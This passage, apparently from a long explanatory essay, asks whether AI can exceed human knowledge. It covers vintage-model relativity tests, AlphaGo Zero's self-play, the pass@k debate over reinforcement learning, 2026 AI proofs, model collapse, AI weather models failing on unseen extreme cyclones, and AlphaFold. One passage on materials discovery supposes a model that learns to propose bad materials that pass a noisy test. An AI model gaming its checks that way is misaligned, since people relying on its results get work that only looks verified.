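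So the model could recognise a better theory that it had failed to find, although it may have been inclined to agree with what it was told. This was a single run, on a model that newer ones have since overtaken. Panchekha allows that the disguise might have made the problem too hard by hiding that the numbers were positions on a sphere, but on the whole thinks the problem was solvable and just beyond that model. Kepler, unlike the model, knew that he was looking at planets from a moving Earth.

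Disguising a discovery works when the discovery consists of finding a pattern in numbers. It would be much harder to disguise the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, since a model would recognise the theories from almost any accurate description. Researchers can also test current models on a discovery too recent for them to have read about. The research group Epoch AI did this in 2026, using a new way of training AI as the discovery.

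### Whether bigger vintage models will settle it

Levine and colleagues planned a successor to talkie at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest historical models. The projects that followed in October, Liu's and the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), extend the method to other languages but have far less training text.

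Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022. Evans suggests that a state-of-the-art model might need 50 trillion words. Most of the missing text was never written, so scanning more libraries won't supply it. Evans proposes training a weaker model on clean old text and having it write variations for a stronger model to learn from. This would keep modern facts out, but nobody has shown that it can make up for such a large shortage.

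In May 2026 a modern AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Zhang quotes, considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. No vintage model comes close to this result. The vintage failures so far therefore mainly reflect small models and poor training text, and are weak evidence for the abstraction barrier.

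### A test that would be decisive

A convincing version of Hassabis's test would need a much stronger vintage model and a design that makes both success and failure informative. It could look like this:

1. Train models with several cutoffs, for example the ends of 1904, 1911 and 1914, on scientific text in all the major languages. Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, already uses several dates. If only the 1914 model succeeds, it probably needed the draft theory that Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913.
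2. Check that the models can do physics. Remove a few lesser-known results from the training text and see whether the models can work them out again. If they can't, their failure to find relativity doesn't mean much.
3. Test the leak detector. Add a known amount of later physics to the training text of a second copy. If the questions meant to expose leakage don't catch that copy, they can't vouch for the clean one. The copy would also show how much leaked text it takes to "discover" relativity.
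4. Give the models only problems that people had written down before the cutoff, with no elevator. Include false leads, such as the apparent irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers of the time suspected an unseen planet, but the irregularities later turned out to come mostly from a wrong figure for the mass of Neptune. A model that invents a new theory of gravity for Uranus as well as for Mercury is only guessing.
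5. Fix the number of attempts in advance and require one final answer with equations. Those equations should give 1.75 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun, with no adjustable number. Mercury's 43 arcseconds would count for less, because the model would have read that figure. Anyone can check the calculation, so the test doesn't need a modern judge.

If the 1904 model passed, it would be very hard to argue that training on human text confines a system to human concepts. If a model passed the second check but still failed on relativity, that would be evidence for this barrier, at least for this kind of training.

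Neither result would show that such a model is reliable. General relativity is a single case, and people chose it because it turned out to be right. To measure reliability, researchers would have to ask the same model for probabilities on several hundred questions that later experiments answered, including many where the most promising theory of the day was wrong. For example, in 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses its electrical resistance when cooled far enough. A model trained on texts up to that year could estimate how likely other metals were to do the same, and at what temperatures. Its calibration across all the questions would be better evidence of reliability than one correct answer about gravity.

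## Learning without human examples where answers can be checked

Researchers can grade a vintage model's answers only because people have since found the right ones. In games and mathematics they don't have to wait, because a verifier, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker, can show immediately whether an answer is right. Training with a verifier has produced the clearest cases so far of AI going beyond what people know.

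### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) left those games out. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules of Go, and it learned by repeating four steps:

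1. **Evaluation.** A neural network receives a position and produces two things: a probability for every possible move (p), and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win (v).
2. **Tree search.** The program tries out 1,600 continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average v of the positions that this move has led to so far, and the other is a bonus proportional to p / (1 + number of earlier visits), which favours promising moves it has hardly tried. The share of visits that each move ends up with is called π (pi).
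3. **Self-play.** The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. **Retraining.** The training procedure adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the improved network.

The quantity that training reduces in the fourth step is

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

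- (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one.
- πᵀ log p multiplies each move's share in the search by the logarithm of the network's probability for it, and adds up the products. With the minus sign, the term is smallest when p equals π.
- θ (theta) stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares.
- c is a small constant, 0.0001, which discourages large weights so that the network doesn't fit the accidents of particular games.

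Suppose the network gave a position a value v of 0.2 and gave each of two moves a probability of 50 per cent. The search gave the same moves 70 and 30 per cent, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.5), or about 0.69. If the network had also given the moves 70 and 30 per cent, the second term would have been about 0.61, the lowest value possible with these search probabilities.

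The search looks ahead, so π is usually a better guide than p. By learning to match π, the network retains part of what the search found, and the next search starts from a better p. Without the game results z, the program would be training on its own estimates with nothing to correct them.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero had several improvements over that version, so Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero then won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started from human games and some hand-made features. The finished network still depended on search, and its rating dropped from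 5,185 to 3,055 without it.

AlphaZero, whose chess concepts grandmasters later studied, used nearly the same method. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs.

Exact rules and self-play replaced human data in this work. The rules let the program generate as many legal games as it needed and look ahead without error, and every game ended with a definite result. Self-play gave the program an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A program playing itself always produces a winner, whereas a beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results.

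Such programs were superhuman at Go but still unreliable in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a strong program that had also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat. KataGo had presumably met few positions with such rings in training, so this looks like a real case of a learner that performs very well on average but fails badly in rare situations.

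### From board games to proofs and programs

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the steps using basic logical axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written independent versions of it in several languages (slides from Lean, 2026), and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

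Lean can therefore serve the same purpose as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, a network proposes the next step of a proof, a tree search explores the possibilities, and Lean rejects any invalid step. Mathematics has no opponent to supply problems, so DeepMind had a language model translate human-written problems into millions of formal ones. A bad translation could still be useful, because Lean can check a proof of whatever it states. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each problem and trained on those first.

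AlphaProof and a geometry program together earned 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems too. One language model both invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program from examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right. For inventing a task, the model earns

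1 − (share of attempts that solve it)

unless no attempt succeeds, in which case it earns nothing. A task that one attempt in eight solves is worth 0.875, while trivial and impossible tasks are worth 0. This rewards the model for staying at the edge of its own ability, much as self-play does in Go. The trained model did slightly better on average than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

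AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, uses a verifier to guide a search without changing the model's weights. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers using 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The school method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

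These systems all rely on more human material than AlphaZero did. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* means that people wrote none of the practice problems, but the model had already learned to program from an enormous amount of human code. AlphaEvolve also needs people to write the evaluator. So it's unclear whether these systems succeed because of the checking or because of the human text they were trained on.

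### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

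A made-up example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters. Before training, the model solves each problem on 2 per cent of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 60 per cent for problem A and reduces it to zero for problem B.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | about 92% |
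| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | about 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the original solves more problems when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with the original models overtaking the trained ones somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems before the training than after it, given 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

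They also found that the original models gave high probability to the kinds of solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't give it new ones.

One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is correct too. By this measure, the trained models outperformed the base models at every k.

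Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

A second objection is that the result depends on how people train the models. Training can reinforce only successful attempts, and Yue and colleagues allowed eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts will include a success less than 1 per cent of the time, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where a model most needs to learn something new, and argues that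 a suitable sequence of problems can take it past its original limit.

The question was still open in 2026. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the standard recipe mostly preserves what the original model could solve, but mentions researchers who think this holds only in fields that pretraining covered well. A revised version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites newer work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that the training mainly activates abilities the model already had.

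The two sides may disagree more in wording than in substance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain every solution, so whether a solution is "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows. If a model would find a proof once in a trillion attempts, and training raises that to once in a hundred, then for practical purposes training has created an ability. The experiments by Yue and colleagues used small models and at most a couple of thousand attempts, so they can't rule out such a gain in larger models.

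### The mathematics of 2026

In February 2026, mathematicians posed ten research questions chosen because they were unlikely to be in any model's training data. AI models solved more than half of them within the week allowed, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains that the model used number theory that had been standard for decades but that hardly anyone had thought to apply to this problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom noted that a person would have had to know this specialised theory, decide to try to prove Erdős wrong and spend serious time on the attempt.

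On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so roughly 9 per cent of them led to a published result. That isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it considered less significant, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that an average solution took about three hours' worth of computing power.

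About 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 42 per cent of the main results. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. None of the three had a Lean proof. The company also revised 14 others. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says he looked through thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

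The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These would help people estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem, but failed attempts don't affect whether a checked proof is correct. This is a big advantage over ordinary forecasts, which people can only judge by the forecaster's record.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks whose points must be coloured according to rules. Each rule links two points, and once the first has a colour, the rule allows only one colour for the second. Suppose some colouring obeys nearly all the rules. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, even finding a colouring that obeys more than a tiny fraction of them is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects an efficient method to exist. As a consequence,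 for a large family of problems, a single known technique, semidefinite programming, already gives the best approximation that any efficient method can reach (Quanta Magazine, 2018).

Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that she called the construction in the proof completely new. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written earlier, describes even the most impressive AI results until then as applications of known techniques. That description fits the Erdős result well. Moshkovitz is only one expert, but few people are better placed to recognise an old idea in this field. Her judgment is considerable evidence against the abstraction barrier, at least inside mathematics. It doesn't settle the pass@k dispute, because OpenAI has released neither the model nor an earlier version of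 it for comparison.

Verifiers can also lead a model to answers that most experts would have rejected. The exponential time hypothesis is about formulas such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)". The n variables in a formula can be set to true or false in 2ⁿ ways, and the hypothesis held that the time needed to find a setting that makes the formula true grows exponentially with n, whatever method is used. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved it, and OpenAI published a Lean proof. A model trained only to predict what computer scientists write would have learned to treat the hypothesis as probably true, because most of them did.

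In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859, with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. No human can read that much, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* observes, but Lean's checker accepted it, so people can know that the hypothesis is true without understanding the proof.

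#### Checking the statement

Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the formal conclusion is what they wanted to know. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a paper and a Lean proof, and a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different proof from the paper's.

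A more serious disagreement concerns the Yang–Mills equations, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. OpenAI's model proved that a quantum theory based on these equations exists in the mathematical sense. Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and accepted it, although they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the model proved a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. The objection is to the choice of statement. Experts can debate that fairly easily because a statement is far shorter than its proof, but a non-expert would have trouble telling who is right.

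### Training on text that nobody has checked

Developers want to generate training data for other subjects too, because human text is running short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that models would reach the limit of available human text, called the "data wall", between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the wall fairly smoothly by training systems on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. It would be simpler to have a model write more text and train the next model on it.

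In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed how training on model-generated text can go wrong. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

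Rare topics disappear first. Suppose one article in 1,000 is about a certain village, and each model writes 1,000 articles in the same proportions as its training data. The chance that none of the new articles is about the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model will learn nothing about the village, and neither will any model after it. Errors also accumulate, because each model is trained on the previous model's mistakes as if they were facts.

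Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that these experiments threw away most or all of the original data at each step, which no developer has to do. In a simple mathematical model, they compared replacing the old data with adding to it. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the new data joins the old, the error is

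1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first model, and this never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. (Here π is the ordinary number 3.14.) Tests with language models and image generators gave similar results.

So developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human data, since adding unchecked text does less harm than replacing good text with it. But in this calculation the error never falls below that of the first model, because the unchecked text contains no information that the model didn't already have.

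In practice, developers usually select or check the text they generate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, it collected about 600,000 worked solutions from an earlier version, keeping only those with correct answers. It then trained smaller models on these and some other examples. Yue and colleagues tested one of the smaller models and found that it beat its original model at every k, unlike the models trained only by reinforcement learning. A model can evidently learn something new from generated text if the text comes from a stronger model and wrong answers are removed.

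Ding and Wang (2026) conclude in *Grounded Scaling* that the world is running short of outside evidence that text is true, not of text itself. They work for the online retailer Alibaba and recommend commerce as a source of such evidence, because it is possible to check whether a payment cleared or a parcel arrived. They have an obvious interest in recommending commerce, but the shortage they describe fits the experiments. Evidence from commerce won't help with most scientific questions, however.

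### Why a proof cannot vouch for the physical world

The axioms of mathematics are true by agreement, so whatever follows from them needs no further test. A physical theory also has to describe what happens. Physicists trusted the Yang–Mills equations long before anyone proved that they were mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they did so because the equations' predictions match measurements extremely well. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* mentions the minimal SU(5) theory, a 1974 attempt to unify three of the four forces, which disagrees with experiment. It implies that a proton lasts around 10³¹ years on average, but detectors have shown that the real figure is more than 10³⁴, at least a thousand times longer. A Lean proof that SU(5) is mathematically sound would be correct, but the theory would still give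 the wrong proton lifetime.

A superintelligence could therefore work out the consequences of a theory with complete certainty and still be wrong about nature. It couldn't even start this way with whale codas, because nobody has axioms from which to derive their meaning.

Scientists have quick tests for many physical questions, such as simulators or simple laboratory measurements, and a model can train on the results. But these tests make errors, which matter more the harder the problem is. Suppose a model proposes new materials, and one proposal in 10,000 would work. A quick test accepts every material that works, but also one in 1,000 of those that don't. Out of a million proposals, it accepts the 100 that work and about 1,000 that don't, so only about one accepted material in eleven works. If the model trained on these results, more than 90 per cent of its rewards would be for materials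 that don't work, and it would mostly learn to propose bad materials that pass the test.

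## Predicting new cases from known laws and simulators

A simulator calculates what known laws imply for a case that nobody has observed. Suppose a cup of coffee starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, and each minute it cools by 10 per cent of the difference between its temperature and the room's. A program can calculate its temperature in one-minute steps. In the first minute the coffee loses 10 per cent of 60 degrees and cools to 74 °C, in the second it loses 10 per cent of 54 degrees, and after ten steps it is at 40.9 °C. The program can do the same for a million other cups without anyone running the experiment.

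The exact answer under this law is 42.1 °C. One-minute steps miss it because the coffee's rate of cooling also changes within each minute. One-second steps come within about 0.02 degrees of it but take 60 times as many calculations. If real coffee also cools by evaporation and the law leaves that out, smaller steps won't correct the resulting error.

Weather simulators work in the same way. They divide the atmosphere into boxes, give each box a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and use the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how every box changes over the next few minutes. Errors can enter in several places:

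- The laws may be wrong, as when Newton's theory gave half the correct bending of starlight. This is rarely the problem with weather, because the basic equations are well established.
- The program may omit a process that matters, such as the way soil dries out in a heatwave.
- The boxes may be too coarse. A thunderstorm can fit inside a box 28 kilometres wide, so programmers add an approximate rule for its average effect.
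- Errors accumulate, because each step starts from the result of the one before. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps has 60 steps. A model that made a storm 1 per cent too strong at every step would end up 82 per cent too high if nothing corrected it.

Good simulators are slow, so researchers often train a neural network to imitate one. They run the simulator on many cases, record each state and the one that follows it, and train the network to predict the second from the first. The network makes a forecast by repeatedly taking its own output as its next input. The models trained on quantum calculations for molecules nobody has made are also fast substitutes for a simulator. Networks trained this way also learn the simulator's errors, which is one reason some researchers, including Richard Sutton, would rather have AI learn from the real world.

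Most AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a record of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model that fills the gaps between them. So physics has already shaped the training data, as Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). But ERA5 covers only weather that has happened.

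### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially by training FourCastNet, an AI weather model, from scratch on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 with the strongest tropical cyclones removed.

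The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed from the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on the five-point hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data. To check whether any errors came just from having less data, they trained a control version on a dataset of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, about Category 5.

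One of them was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour within a day. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each version, using slightly different starting conditions and five separately trained copies. In nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. The model predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated a mistake.

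The other storms gave the same result. If a forecast started when a storm was stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it towards the range it had been trained on. Yet this version was as good as the others at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. This is a physical example of the danger Li and Teng described mathematically, that a model with excellent average scores can make a large error in a rare situation.

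The training data still contained many storms with very low pressure from outside the tropics, but these did not help. Such storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released as water vapour condenses. The two also have different patterns of wind and pressure.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. When the researchers removed strong storms in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model forecast strengthening for every storm it was tested on in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on the full dataset. In the domain-shift bound, λ seems to be small between oceans, because cyclones work much the same way in both.

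Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relation. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's curved path and the turning Earth. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, neither the full version nor the one without strong storms satisfied this relation. So a model can forecast intense storms fairly well without reproducing the physics that governs them, much as the network trained on orbits predicted positions without finding Newton's law. It also suggests that the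 second version failed mainly because it lacked examples.

#### Rain in Dubai and records elsewhere

A real storm in the Dubai area fits this explanation. In April 2024 it brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the models' training data was 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 millimetres.

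The researchers say a model could predict such an event by extrapolation, learning from weaker storms in the same place, or by translocation, learning from equally strong storms of the same type in other places. The training data contained many such storms from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. The evidence for translocation is weaker here than in the cyclone experiment, because they did not retrain the models without those storms, which would have taken too much computing.

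Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest values between 1979 and 2017 for each place on land and each calendar month as the records, then collected every case in 2020 that broke one, including 162,751 for heat. A single heatwave counts many times because it covers many places. GraphCast and FuXi, two AI models, were more accurate than HRES, the leading physical model, on ordinary temperatures. On the records, HRES was more accurate than all the AI models at nearly every forecast length. The AI errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old record.

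Choosing cases by what happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers also compared the models on cases where the forecasts had passed the old record. HRES still did better. However, the AI models in this study all produced a single forecast, and training a model to do that tends to pull its predictions towards the average of the possible outcomes.

### The hurricane model that forecasters use

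Newer models generate many possible futures instead of one average. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which normally generates 50 possible futures and can generate 1,000. The model learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only about 10 megabytes of data on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

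DeepMind's model predicted the positions of storms from 2023 and 2024 five days ahead with an average error of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physical system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model with far finer resolution. For both position and wind strength, it gained about a day or more of lead time, comparable to a decade of progress with conventional models. By early September 2026 it was the most accurate public model for storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and was more accurate than even the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

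The model is also fairly well calibrated. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread of the forecasts matches the typical size of their errors. For storm tracks, the ratio of the two was close to 1 at most forecast lengths. For wind strength, the spread was slightly too small, though the shortfall was much smaller than in the systems the model was compared with.

Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. The results do challenge that view for rare extremes. But for each test year, the researchers retrained the model on data from all earlier years, which included many Category 5 storms. Nobody has reported repeating the deletion experiment on this model, so it's unclear how it would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

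The small table of cyclones, ten megabytes in size, probably explains much of the improvement in wind strength. ERA5 and similar records hold terabytes of gridded weather but are too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds, so models that learn only from them predict winds that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), reports tests of several AI models on 178 cyclones. One of the models was FGN, a DeepMind weather model built by the same method. For about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms that could be compared, FGN gave the true path a higher probability than the European physical system did. But its strongest winds were still too weak, even after its developers had trained it further on better data.

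Forecasters still use physical models alongside DeepMind's model. Adding it to the National Hurricane Center's blend of models improved track forecasts by 28 per cent on average and wind forecasts by 6 per cent. The blend without DeepMind's model predicted wind strength several days ahead better than DeepMind's model did alone. Brown told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists still decide which to believe.

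### Keeping part of the physics

One way to predict beyond the record is to keep the equations known to hold and learn only the rest. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes hybrid models that do this. NeuralGCM, developed at Google, solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds and rain.

Climate change is a demanding test, since the oceans may become warmer than at any time in the training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI and hybrid models trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014. The models reproduced the past climate about as well as a conventional physical model, and most had smaller errors. The researchers then raised all ocean temperatures by 2 and by 4 degrees. Physical models predict that the land will warm more than the sea. A higher-resolution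 version of NeuralGCM and a purely learned model called DLESyM gave similar results, but three other learned models predicted that the land would cool.

Good scores on past climate did not reveal this problem. Building physics into the model also doesn't seem strictly necessary, because DLESyM managed without it. Researchers can check these answers only against another simulator, not against observations. If the physical models share an error, a learned model that agrees with them will have it too.

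Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) examined NeuralGCM in more detail in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. With oceans 4 degrees warmer, NeuralGCM predicted that rainfall would increase by 4.1 per cent per degree, compared with 3.4 per cent in the physical models. It predicted that the air near the ground would warm by 0.75 degrees for each degree of ocean warming, compared with 1.05 in the physical models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall in warming because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land responds.

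NeuralGCM did worse on other results. In the physical models, the southern jet stream, a band of strong westerly winds, shifts towards the pole as the oceans warm, but in NeuralGCM it shifted towards the equator. NeuralGCM also cooled the air high above the tropics far too much. In the real record, the lower stratosphere cooled while the oceans warmed, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and damage to the ozone layer. NeuralGCM's inputs included neither, so it probably learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere and applied that pattern in simulations where it does not necessarily hold.

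Simulators can also supply the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, a 2022 storm that moved north over the Atlantic, until it turned towards the US East Coast in a weather model, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Sun and colleagues suggest adding extreme storms from physical simulators to the training data of AI models. This should help if the simulated storms are realistic, which is hardest to verify for storms that nobody has seen.

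### The shapes of proteins

Researchers who predict protein structure know the relevant laws but have had more success predicting from measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. A simulator could in principle calculate the folding from the forces between atoms, but it has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps.

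DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, mostly avoids this calculation. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. For each new protein, it also receives the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may stop the protein from working unless the other changes too, so the two tend to change together over millions of years. By comparing many related sequences, a model can infer which parts of the chain are close together in the folded protein.

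In a 2020 competition on proteins whose structures were not yet public, AlphaFold 2 typically predicted the position of the chain with an error of about the width of an atom. Its accuracy fell considerably for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. So it could predict shapes that nobody had measured, including many unlike any in the archive of known structures, but it relied heavily on the related sequences that evolution had produced.

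AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts the pose (position and orientation) of a molecule, such as a drug, bound to a protein. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on about 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. The models predicted poses well when the archive already contained a similar molecule in a similar pocket, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the similarity decreased.

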